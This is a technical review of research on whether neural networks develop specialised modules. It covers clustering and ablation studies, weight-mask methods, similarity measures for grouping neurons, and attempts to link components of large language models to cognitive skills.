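In Lan and colleagues' most striking result on digits, removing a first-layer community reduced accuracy on the digit 3 by 32.57 percentage points, compared with less than 6 for 1 and 2. They did not report a comparison with random groups of the same size. In the digit classifiers that Hod and colleagues tested, random groups typically had a wider class range than clusters, so a large effect on one digit is not enough to show that a community is unusually specialised.

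In a pruning test comparing ways of grouping neurons, a network that kept only the communities InnerSightNet identified as important classified cats and dogs with 93.6 per cent accuracy using 70 channels. An approach based on the work of Hod and colleagues needed 81 channels for 93.5 per cent. This suggests that InnerSightNet is slightly better for choosing which channels to keep, but not that the network uses these communities as parts. A random selection of 70 channels, with the same number from each layer, would have been a useful baseline, especially as 82 of the 128 channels in the last convolutional layer could be switched off without reducing accuracy.

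Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a more informative control. They compared networks trained to have separate clusters with networks trained normally. They switched off each cluster to test whether it was necessary for recognising a class, and switched off all the others to test whether it was sufficient. On CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Clusters in the normally trained networks also specialised in different classes. Without that control, the truck result would have looked like a benefit of the modular training.

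## Sub-networks separated by design

If the clusters in a trained network don't specialise, the clustering algorithm may have grouped the wrong neurons, or good separation may not be enough to make a group specialise. Béna and Goodman ruled out the first explanation in their 2021 experiment by fixing the groups before training.

### Two halves that need to share one bit

Each half of the network has 100 units and sees only its own handwritten digit. The halves are recurrent, meaning that the units in each pass their activations to one another over several time steps. The units within a half are densely connected, and p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that the experimenters include.

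The task depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. If the two digits have the same parity, the network must output, say, the left one, and if they differ it must output the right one. The answer for 3 and 7 is then 3, and the answer for 3 and 8 is 8. Each half can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit of information from the other half, which is whether the other digit is odd or even. Sending the digit's full identity would take about 3.3 bits.

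The modularity score follows directly from p. If each half has n units, it has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between the halves. The fraction of connections inside a group is therefore 1/(1 + p). The halves have equal total degree, so the share expected by chance is 1/2, and

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

The table gives some values for halves of 100 units.

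| Q | p | Connections in each direction | Average per receiving unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 1,765 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 1,111 | 11 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 101 | 1 |
| 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |

Q barely changes with p when few connections remain. Cutting the connections from 10,000 to 1,765 raises Q by 0.35, but cutting them from 101 to 1 raises it by only 0.01.

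Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. First, they froze the trained network and retrained a narrow bottleneck layer to name one of the digits from the activity of one half. Second, they searched for a weight mask, a subset of the weights sufficient to recognise one digit, and checked which half those weights were in. Third, they measured how strongly a half's activity correlated between examples that shared one digit but not the other.

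The halves may fail to specialise even at Q = 0.35, which is 70 per cent of the maximum for two groups. Two of the three measures rose only above Q = 0.49, when about 1 per cent of the cross-connections remained. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to infer function from wiring. At Q = 0.35, only 15 per cent of a half's connections lead to the other half. In the pruned digit classifiers that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout, about 70 per cent of a typical group's connection weight left the group. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because those classifiers had 12 groups and Béna and Goodman's Q counts connections but ignores their trained strengths. But the groups in the classifiers were clearly much less isolated than halves that had failed to specialise.

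### Smaller modules and new measures

The final version of the work, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, uses modules of only 25 units, which can solve the task but have little capacity to spare. It keeps the correlation measure and has two others:

- Probing trains a separate network to identify each digit from one module's activity.
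- Ablation trains a single readout to identify the digits from both modules, then masks one module and records the loss of accuracy.

For each measure, let s(m,k) be the strength of the link between module m and digit k, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The specialisation of the network is

½ × | [s(1,1) − s(1,2)] − [s(2,1) − s(2,2)] |

Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 46 per cent of the time. Chance is 10 per cent, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.4. If both modules are like this, the specialisation is 0.5.

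The main result held after these changes. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Because the three measures agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of how specialisation was defined in one of them.

However, the scores show where information is available, not which module produced it. If module 1 recognises a 7 and sends the answer to module 2, a probe can read the 7 from both modules, so the specialisation score falls even though module 1 alone received the picture and recognised the digit. The ablation measure has the same limitation because it relies on a newly trained readout instead of the network's own answer. Béna and Goodman recognise a related problem. When each module has its own output, the network uses the more confident one, and often one module ends up determining most of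 the answers while the other supplies context. They acknowledge that this could be a division of labour, though their measures treat it as a lack of specialisation.

Measurements over time support this reading. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at every step and controlled when the modules could communicate. With many cross-connections, specialisation dropped as soon as communication began and then stayed level. When they added fresh noise to the pictures at each step, so that the other module always had new information, specialisation kept falling. If one digit appeared before the other, both modules at first specialised in the visible digit. A partition of the neurons can't represent these changes, since it puts each neuron in the same group at every step.

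The high specialisation at the sparse end is also less impressive than it looks, since it may have arisen simply because almost nothing crossed between the modules. Béna and Goodman report an accuracy of only about 60 per cent when communication is extremely sparse. A network with no communication between its modules could do about as well by recognising both digits and always naming the right-hand one. That would be correct in the half of cases where the parities differ, and in another 10 per cent where the two digits are identical.

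### When specialisation does emerge

A stronger test gives both modules both digits, so that the inputs no longer force the modules to specialise. Specialisation was lower, but it still appeared when the modules were very small. Béna and Goodman explain that a module with too few neurons to recognise both digits can handle only one, so the other module has to handle the second. The small number of neurons mattered most here, while with separate inputs the main factor was the number of connections between the modules.

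The modules didn't specialise when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialised more when each module had its own set of letters to recognise. A shared output layer and a five-neuron bottleneck before the output also increased specialisation.

These results suggest that no particular value of Q marks the point where groups begin to specialise. Ten connections in each direction give a Q of 0.484 with modules of 25 units, but 0.499 with modules of 100. If the number of connections determines how much information passes between modules, larger modules will need a Q even closer to the maximum to specialise.

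It is less clear whether the result extends to tasks that need more communication. In one respect the parity task is the most favourable case for specialisation, since the modules could separate almost completely and still solve it. If they share more information than necessary even here, modules that need to communicate more will presumably share at least as much. But because the parity task needs so little communication, most of the cross-connections are free to carry unnecessary information. In a harder task, useful information might take up that capacity, and small modules might have to divide the work. The networks are also tiny, and the measures consider only the two modules that the experimenters built, so they could miss a specialised group that includes neurons from both.

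The later paper *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (Sharma, Goodman and Akarca, 2026) proposes that structural modules become functional ones only if the indirect paths through a network also stay within the modules. This could explain why so few connections between the halves are enough to mix them. At Q = 0.49, a unit receives on average only one direct connection from the other half, but the units within each half are densely connected, so a signal that crosses at one point can reach the rest of that half a step later.

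Sharma and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. The inputs came in four groups of four, and the networks had to average the noisy signals in each group over five time steps. The ideal routing from inputs to outputs therefore consists of four separate blocks. The weights between hidden units had a correlation of only 0.24 with this pattern. When they multiplied the weights along every path from an input to an output and summed the products, giving longer paths less influence, the correlation rose to 0.99.

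The contrast makes the weights seem less informative than they are. Hidden units have no natural order, so four perfect blocks could still correlate poorly with the ideal pattern if the units were listed in a different order. Community detection would find those blocks in any order. The high figure is unsurprising, because adding up all the paths comes close to calculating what the network does to its inputs, and these networks had learned the task almost perfectly. The sum over paths describes how inputs are routed to outputs, but doesn't assign hidden units to parts. Sharma and colleagues suggest calculating the sum for networks with different levels of structural modularity, which would test their explanation directly.

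### Penalising long connections

Another response is to train networks to have separate parts and then extract them. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents moved around small grids in three tasks: reaching a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, doing the same in three dimensions, and going to the correct one of two keys.

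The network that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position on a plane and added a penalty to training:

λ × sum over the weights of log[(d − 0.95)|w| + 1]

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the neurons it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distances range from 1 for neurons directly opposite each other to about 1.41, so the penalty on a small weight is about nine times as large on the longest connection as on the shortest. The logarithm makes the penalty on one large weight smaller than the penalty on two smaller weights with the same total. During training, the most strongly connected neurons could also swap places with others in their layer if this reduced the penalty. After training with the penalty, Soligo and colleagues removed the weakest weights and neurons, then trained the network further without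 the penalty.

The search for modules began with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise Q and then tries merging whole groups. It works poorly on layered networks because it tends to split a module into pieces at different depths, and it groups input neurons together because each connects to so many others. A modified version leaves out the inputs at first, adds them later, and then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores, isolation and alignment. Isolation is the average share of a group's connection weight that stays inside the group. Alignment measures how well the grouping agrees with another one based on correlated activity, using the adjusted Rand index.

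With the strongest penalty, the modified algorithm raised isolation from 0.80 to 0.95 and alignment from 0.38 to 0.83. These gains aren't evidence that the algorithm's modules are more faithful, because it searched for groups with high values of these same scores. Isolation also isn't corrected for chance, and merging connected groups tends to increase it. With the weakest penalty, alignment was only 0.24 even after this search, so the groups based on weights and those based on activity had little in common.

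Changing the weights gives better evidence. Soligo and colleagues either set all of a module's parameters to −50, to disable it, or reversed their signs, to make it act wrongly. They then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of moves along the axis that each module appeared to control.

| Network | Module's axis | Unchanged | Set to −50 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
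| 3D obstacles | Forward/backward | 36.1 | 6.3 | 83.7 |
| 3D obstacles | Left/right | 42.6 | 6.2 | 97.0 |
| 3D obstacles | Up/down | 21.3 | 6.0 | 89.6 |
| Keys, strong penalty | Up/down | 51.0 | 2.4 | 98.6 |
| Keys, strong penalty | Left/right | 49.0 | 3.0 | 98.9 |
| Keys, weak penalty | Up/down | 50.1 | 4.8 | 78.4 |
| Keys, weak penalty | Left/right | 49.9 | 28.0 | 17.9 |

Disabling a module suppressed movement along its own axis, but the agent still moved along the others, a pattern called double dissociation. Part of this effect is built in, because a module extends to the output neurons for its axis, so weights of −50 can push those outputs down whatever the module normally computes. Soligo and colleagues did not report the effect of changing random groups of the same size.

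The reversed signs are more informative. If a module computes which way to go along an axis, reversing it should send the agent the wrong way along that axis. This seems to have happened in the two networks with stronger penalties, where the agent moved along the affected axis most of the time but almost never reached its target by doing so. In the weakly penalised network, however, reversing the left/right module made the agent move up and down 82 per cent of the time. The simple description of the modules predicted the effects of the interventions well only where training had separated the modules more strongly.

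Soligo and colleagues also point out that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the proportion of moves that ended in failure. But the episodes became much longer, and with the forward/backward module disabled, the share of episodes that succeeded fell from 77 to 40 per cent.

At the point where modules emerged, training for locality had modestly lowered the success rate, by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task, 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training also took 17 per cent longer, but the networks had at least around 90 per cent fewer parameters. Stronger penalties separated the modules further, but they also changed how the agents solved the obstacle tasks, making them increasingly ignore the obstacles and attend to the goal. In the key task, both modules continued to use the input that identified the correct key, however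 strong the penalty was, because movement along either axis depended on it.

### Making groups compete

A network can also develop specialised groups without any pressure on its weights. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into modules, usually four. For each image, the module with the strongest total activation wins, and the network sets the others to zero. An extra training term rewards a clear winner for each image and an even spread of wins across all images. This term doesn't use class labels, so any link between modules and classes must come from the competition and the ordinary classification task.

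They measured this link by mutual information, which is how much one can learn about an image's class from knowing which module won. With four modules, it can't exceed 1.39. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it was 0.649 with competition, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network where they divided the same layer into four blocks. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with competition and 58.8 per cent without. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

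A third network was trained with the method of Golechha and colleagues, which concentrates the weights within groups. Its accuracy was 57.7 per cent, but its mutual information was 0.049, hardly more than in the ordinary network. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that separate wiring does not necessarily produce separate functions.

Rossigneux and Haroun also ran an ablation test, which complicates the comparison. They assigned each class to the module that responded most strongly to it. They then removed each module and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell on its own classes and on all the others. The table covers the second and third of three fully connected hidden layers.

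| Training | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Concentrated weights | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Concentrated weights | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, competition produced almost the same difference as ordinary training, even though the ordinary network's modules were arbitrary blocks of neurons. This is probably because the test assigns each class to the block that responds most to it, and removing that block is likely to hurt the class more than average, whether or not the block is a meaningful part. The network with concentrated weights had the largest difference in that layer, despite its low mutual information. However, its classes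 were very unevenly distributed among the modules. Competition had a clear advantage over ordinary training only in the third layer.

Another control shows that a module can be linked to certain classes without being able to classify them alone. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same competitive term but kept all the modules on. Its modules became linked to classes too, but the network performed poorly when only the winner was active. Conversely, a network they trained with competition in both the second and third layers classified 59.4 per cent of images correctly with one winner per layer but only 36.2 per cent with every module on, because its modules had learned to work alone.

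### Evidence about ordinary training

The methods that separated these networks into modules partly created those modules, so finding them doesn't show that an ordinary network has similar parts. The ordinary networks used as controls are more relevant, and most of them show little separation. Golechha and colleagues found that clusters in normally trained networks specialised in different classes, but Rossigneux and Haroun found almost no information about the class in the blocks of an ordinary network. These results are compatible, because a clustering algorithm may find specialised groups that a division into arbitrary blocks would miss.

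A task with two independent parts is easier for ordinary training to separate. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks to store two independent bits, each of which could be switched on or off at any time. They also trained networks to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. During training, they penalised the estimated amount of information shared between two halves of the network. The networks performed well, and each half took on its own function. The published version, *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, reports that without the penalty, neurons in the memory task responded to mixtures of the two bits, though the task didn't require it.

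With the penalty, the halves developed separate patterns of activity before their connections separated, and the wiring never became more than moderately modular. Tomoda and colleagues infer that specialisation probably drives the change in wiring rather than the other way round. If that is right, a search based on the weights could miss functional groups that are already visible in the network's activity.

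## Grouping neurons by their inputs or by their effects

Two neurons might count as doing the same thing if they respond to the same features of the input, or if they have the same effect on the output. To test whether the choice of definition matters, Lange and colleagues clustered the same layers using several measures of similarity.

### Four measures of similarity

In these formulas, h_i is the activation of neuron i, x_p is a pixel of the input image, y_o is one of the network's outputs, and L is the loss, the error that training reduces. A derivative such as ∂h_i/∂x_p is the rate at which h_i changes with x_p. All averages are over test images.

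- Activity covariance is high if two neurons' activations rise and fall together from image to image: | average of (h_i − mean of h_i)(h_j − mean of h_j) |
- Input sensitivity is high if changing the same pixels affects both neurons: | average of the sum over pixels of (∂h_i/∂x_p)(∂h_j/∂x_p) |
- Output sensitivity is high if changing either neuron affects the same outputs: | average of the sum over outputs of (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j) |
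- Loss curvature is high if the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the value of the other: | average of ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j |

Because of the absolute values, two neurons that always change in opposite directions count as similar.

Covariance and input sensitivity depend on what drives a neuron, so replacing all the later layers would not change them. Output sensitivity and loss curvature depend on how the neuron's activation affects the rest of the network.

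Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides the similarity of neurons i and j by √(S_ii × S_jj), where S_ii is neuron i's similarity to itself. This turns covariance into correlation and prevents a few highly variable neurons from dominating the result. But large variations may matter most, so Lange and colleagues kept both versions, for a total of eight measures.

### Two families that disagree

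They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, nine at each of 30 settings that varied the strength of an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or dropout. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80 per cent accuracy, leaving 249. For each layer and measure, an algorithm searched for the partition with the highest Q. It could return any number of groups, but rarely returned more than six. They repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks.

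Lange and colleagues found that the upstream measures largely agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little. They had expected all eight measures to give similar partitions. They compared only partitions of the same layer in the same network, so the disagreement must come from the measures. When networks were trained with weak penalties or little dropout, even the upstream measures hardly agreed with each other. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream partitions agreed moderately with the unnormalised downstream ones.

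Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, probably because of their formulas. In a ReLU network, small changes to a neuron pass through the later layers linearly. If J is the matrix of derivatives ∂y_o/∂h_i, output sensitivity is based on JᵀJ and loss curvature on JᵀHJ, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. An untrained digit classifier gives each of the ten answers a probability of about 0.1. With the usual classification loss, H then has 0.09 on its diagonal and −0.01 elsewhere, which is close to a tenth of the identity matrix. The two measures are therefore almost proportional before training, so their agreement is weak evidence that the groups identified by either one are real parts of the network.

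The gap between input-based and effect-based groupings also existed before training, and training narrowed it only slightly. In an untrained network, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are unrelated random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the groupings to match. The small effect of training is more surprising. However, Lange and colleagues note that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, and they did not ablate any clusters to see which grouping better described the parts the network used.

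### Dropout and near-copies

Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had also expected it to lower Q, by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but the neurons within each group became more alike. A network trained with dropout can't rely on any single neuron, so it probably helps to have near-copies that supply the same information when one is missing.

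A high Q can therefore indicate redundancy. If a layer of 64 neurons contained only two unrelated signals, each copied 32 times, it would reach the highest possible Q for two groups. The groups would be real, but dividing the layer into them would show little except that it had many spare neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

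### One network with two correct groupings

Grouping a layer's neurons by their inputs and grouping them by their effects can both be right. Suppose a small network controls a greenhouse. Its inputs are temperature and humidity, its outputs control a fan and a sprinkler, and it has four linear hidden neurons.

| Neuron | Responds to | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Temperature | Fan |
| B | Temperature | Sprinkler |
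| C | Humidity | Fan |
| D | Humidity | Sprinkler |

Neurons A and B always have the same activation but drive different machines. Let every weight be 1, and let temperature and humidity vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The upstream similarities, covariance and input sensitivity, are 1 for the pairs A–B and C–D and 0 for all other pairs. Output sensitivity, a downstream similarity, is 1 for A–C and B–D and 0 for the rest. Loss curvature, also downstream, has the same values if the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Grouping A with B and C with D gives a Q of 0.5 on the upstream similarities, the maximum for two groups, and −0.5 on the downstream ones. Grouping A with C and B with D gives −0.5 upstream and 0.5 downstream.

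Ablation can't settle which grouping is correct. Removing A and B stops the network from reacting to temperature but not to humidity, and removing C and D does the reverse. Removing A and C disables the fan but not the sprinkler, and removing B and D does the reverse. Each grouping passes a test of double dissociation if the experimenter tests the pair of functions that matches it. The upstream grouping is useful for predicting the effects of a faulty thermometer, and the downstream grouping for finding out why the fan has stopped.

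Researchers have found a similar gap in language models using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described both the text that activates a feature and the words that become more likely when they intervene on it. They studied 215 features of the small language model Gemma-2-2B for which both descriptions passed their tests. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of these features. Most of the differing descriptions were still related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations like Malibu and Puglia. For about 7 per cent of the features, the researchers could not establish a connection. One of these responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

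Mistaking what a feature responds to for what it does can cause large practical problems. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary" but doesn't make the model write about primary things. When they amplified it a lot, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering means pushing the model's text towards a chosen concept, and it was two to three times as effective when they chose features by their effect on the output.

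### Finding the weights that a sub-task needs

Another approach is to specify the function first and then search for the part of the network that performs it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with individual weights instead of neurons. They argue that a neuron can act as a mere wire, carrying signals for several computations that use different weights. Their method learns a mask, which is a list of the weights to keep:

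1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an adjustable number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). This probability starts at 0.9.
3. Run the network on the sub-task alone, keeping or deleting each weight at random according to its probability. Adjust the numbers to reduce the error plus a constant α times the sum of all the l values. The extra term favours deleting weights that the sub-task doesn't need.
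4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

The mask keeps each weight unchanged or deletes it, because rescaling weights could make the network compute something new. A low value of α keeps unnecessary weights, and a high value deletes necessary ones. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the whole task and raising α until accuracy began to fall, then lowering α slightly.

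A mask identifies weights that are sufficient for a sub-task. To test whether the network also needs them, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask, deleting those weights and keeping the rest. They did this with a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on two arithmetic tasks. In one, the network either added or multiplied two numbers, with the same input and output neurons for both operations. In the other, it calculated two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. Both tasks used only the last two digits of each answer, so guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time.

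| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that sub-task (%) | Accuracy on the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | Addition | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2 | 1 |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Second sum | 21 | 92 |
| LSTM | First sum | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Second sum | 2 | 99 |

The two sums show a clear double dissociation, even though both parts of the network perform the same operation. Addition and multiplication are different operations, but removing the weights for one usually ruined the other too. The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers, which both operations have to use, and less in the hidden layers, so the network didn't necessarily mix the two calculations throughout. Multiplication also needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing them was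 bound to do more damage.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how the network processes it. A network that has to add in two places tends to learn addition twice. To check that the method could detect sharing, they copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the two. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

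Reuse was also rare in a task where it should have been easy. They trained one network on 11 versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. A new first layer could undo each shuffle and leave the later layers to recognise digits as before, so in principle every later weight could be shared. But less than 20 per cent of those weights were shared until the network ran out of unused ones.

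Csordás and colleagues also used masks to find weights that specialised in single classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes and tested it on all ten. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent, with little effect on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often share a blue background. Hod and colleagues found hardly any clusters that specialised in classes, but they removed groups of whole neurons that an algorithm had chosen without reference to the classes. The mask results may also overstate specialisation. When the mask is trained without aeroplanes, "aeroplane" is never the correct answer, so deleting weights that favour this answer can reduce the error, even if those weights also respond to other classes.

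### Working sub-networks in random weights

The most serious objection to this method is that a mask can create a working sub-network instead of finding one. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) introduced the "supermask", a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance, and reported 80 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with untrained weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a sub-network inside a large image network with random weights. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a smaller trained network, on ImageNet.

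This is possible because there are so many masks. Suppose a random sub-network has a tiny probability q of being good enough. If there are S sub-networks, and we treat them as independent, the probability that none is good enough is (1 − q)^S. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so S is enormous and this probability can be close to zero. Choosing a mask is a way of training the network, so a masked network's success on a sub-task doesn't prove that the original network contained a part for it.

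Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks had already learned the task, so the easiest way for a mask to do well is to select the sub-network that performs it. They tested this by masking only the early or only the late layers. If the mask had made those layers compute something new, the unmasked layers should no longer have been able to use their results. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except one, a very large network for the two sums with its early layers masked.

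Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested the objection in *Break It Down* by using untrained networks as a control. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four images or sentences, using a rule with two parts. In one task, three of the images showed a shape that was both inside another and touching it. For each part of the rule, the researchers trained a mask to pick out a sub-network. Even in untrained networks, this found sub-networks that could apply one part of the rule and not the other. However, removing a sub-network often selectively damaged the matching part in trained networks, but not in untrained ones. The effect of removal differed significantly from the untrained control in three of six cases for the image network ResNet-50, and in all four for the language network BERT-Small.

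Inverted masks are therefore better evidence than masks alone, but an untrained network is an imperfect control for them because it has not learned the behaviour that removal is supposed to disrupt. Redundancy also makes inverted masks harder to interpret. When Csordás and colleagues deleted one sum's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers complete, accuracy on that sum was still around 90 per cent. They suggest that the hidden layers contain several sub-networks that can each do the addition. If so, a mask picks out one set of weights that can perform the function, but the network may also use others.

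### Whether a group has one function

We can't give a single answer to what a group of neurons does until we specify which inputs, outputs and sub-tasks to consider. Neurons A and B in the greenhouse example share an input but not an output. The weights for a + b perform addition, but calling them "the addition module" would wrongly imply that c + d also depends on them.

Some descriptions are still better than others, because an intervention can show that an answer to a specific question is wrong. For example, someone who thinks that A and B both control the fan can remove B and see that the fan still works normally.

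A question about how a feature affects a model's outputs may need to specify the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from a language model, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in its predictions. The changes rarely followed a consistent direction, especially for features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the text, where the right output depends on the word. Such a feature can be accurately described as "copies the earlier word", but not by any fixed list of words that it promotes.

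A description that links inputs to outputs can help us predict more than one that covers only inputs or only outputs. If we know only that neurons A and B respond to temperature, we can predict that a broken thermometer will affect both, but not which machine will malfunction if we remove A.

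## Skills and groups of components in language models

Language models have billions of weights and abilities that range from grammar to arithmetic, so dividing their components into a few meaningful groups would be especially useful for explaining them. Two studies have looked for such groups. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used an algorithm to form the groups, then compared them with categories of human cognition and found almost no match. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, started with the categories, looked for the neurons behind each one, and found a close match.

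### Linking weight matrices to skills

Bhandari and colleagues studied three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama 2, a version of it trained for chat, and Vicuna, another chat model built on Llama. The components they grouped are whole weight matrices, each containing millions of weights. Every layer has seven of these matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP.

They linked these components to skills through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions:

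1. They listed 53 skills from cognitive science, such as planning, working memory and empathy. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then named the skills that each question requires, for up to 100 questions per dataset.
2. They pruned the model separately for each dataset. The pruning program estimates how much the error on that dataset would change without a given weight, and removes the weights that seem to matter least.
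3. They scored how important each component is to each dataset: importance = (1 − |change in accuracy after pruning|) × (share of the component's weights that survive)
4. For each skill and component, they multiplied the number of questions in a dataset that need the skill by the component's importance to that dataset, and added up the results over all the datasets.

To measure the connection between two components, the researchers multiplied the components' totals for each skill and added up the products. They then used the Louvain algorithm to search for communities. Its results vary from run to run, so they ran it 100 times and grouped the components that most often ended up together.

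These communities group matrices that matter for the same skills, so a matrix in an early layer and one in a late layer can belong to the same community even if neither sends its output directly to the other. The communities are therefore not structural modules, and they can't show which components exchange information.

The scores also depend heavily on the datasets. The accuracy term in step 3 is the same for every component, so its only effect is to give less weight to datasets on which pruning changed accuracy a lot. If GPT-3.5 always names two skills together, those skills will have identical links to every component, whatever happens inside the model being studied.

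### Comparing communities with cognitive categories

The researchers built a second network the same way, this time connecting skills that depend on the same components. They compared its communities with four standard categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. For this comparison, they mainly used the adjusted Rand index, which scores the agreement between two groupings of the same items.

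The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, either by putting both items together or by keeping them apart. Suppose there are three language tasks and three maths tasks, and an algorithm puts two of the language tasks in one group and everything else in another. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.667. But random groupings with the same group sizes would agree on 0.507 of the pairs on average. The adjusted index corrects for this:

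adjusted index = (Rand index − expected value) ÷ (maximum value − expected value)

Here it is (0.667 − 0.507)/(1 − 0.507) = 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

The index for the skill communities stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models, however much of the model Bhandari and colleagues pruned, so the communities matched the cognitive categories no better than random groups would. The models may organise skills differently from people, or the categories may be unsuitable. For example, the list of skills includes echoic memory, a brief memory for sounds, which a text-only model has no obvious use for.

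The communities of components looked more promising, because each had a significantly different mix of skills. But the algorithm had grouped the components by their links to skills, so differences between the groups are expected. A fairer test would form the communities using half of the datasets and compare their skills on the other half.

The communities were also not well separated. The researchers measured each component's participation coefficient, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of its connections that go to each community. It is 0 if all the connections go to a single community. For most components it was above 0.6, which means that no community received more than about 63 per cent of such a component's connections.

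### Fine-tuning as a test of function

If a community is responsible for certain skills, training its components might be a good way to improve those skills. To test this, Bhandari and colleagues matched each community with datasets that needed a similar mix of skills, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on those datasets. They changed only the matching community in one condition, an equal number of random components from outside it in another, and all the components in a third.

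Training all the components gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching community did not give significantly higher accuracy than training random components, even though its weights changed more. Bhandari and colleagues infer that the models store knowledge in a distributed way, and compare them to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised regions depend heavily on each other. The comparison is only an analogy, since they did not analyse data from animal brains.

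The result counts against using the communities to decide which components to train. It is weaker evidence about what the components did before training, because fine-tuning shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where the model already performs it. A component could be essential for arithmetic but already do its part well, so that further training adds little. Another could have no role in arithmetic before training and acquire one, since changing almost any matrix affects what later layers receive. Even if training the matching community had clearly worked best, the result would have been ambiguous, because some weights may be easier to train.

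The control was also quite strict, because for each matrix in the community, the "random" set contained a matrix of the same type from only one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers may do similar work, so the two sets could perform alike even if skills were concentrated in a certain part of the model. Testing whether a community performs a skill would require ablating it before any fine-tuning and comparing the effect with that of ablating random components from both nearby and distant layers.

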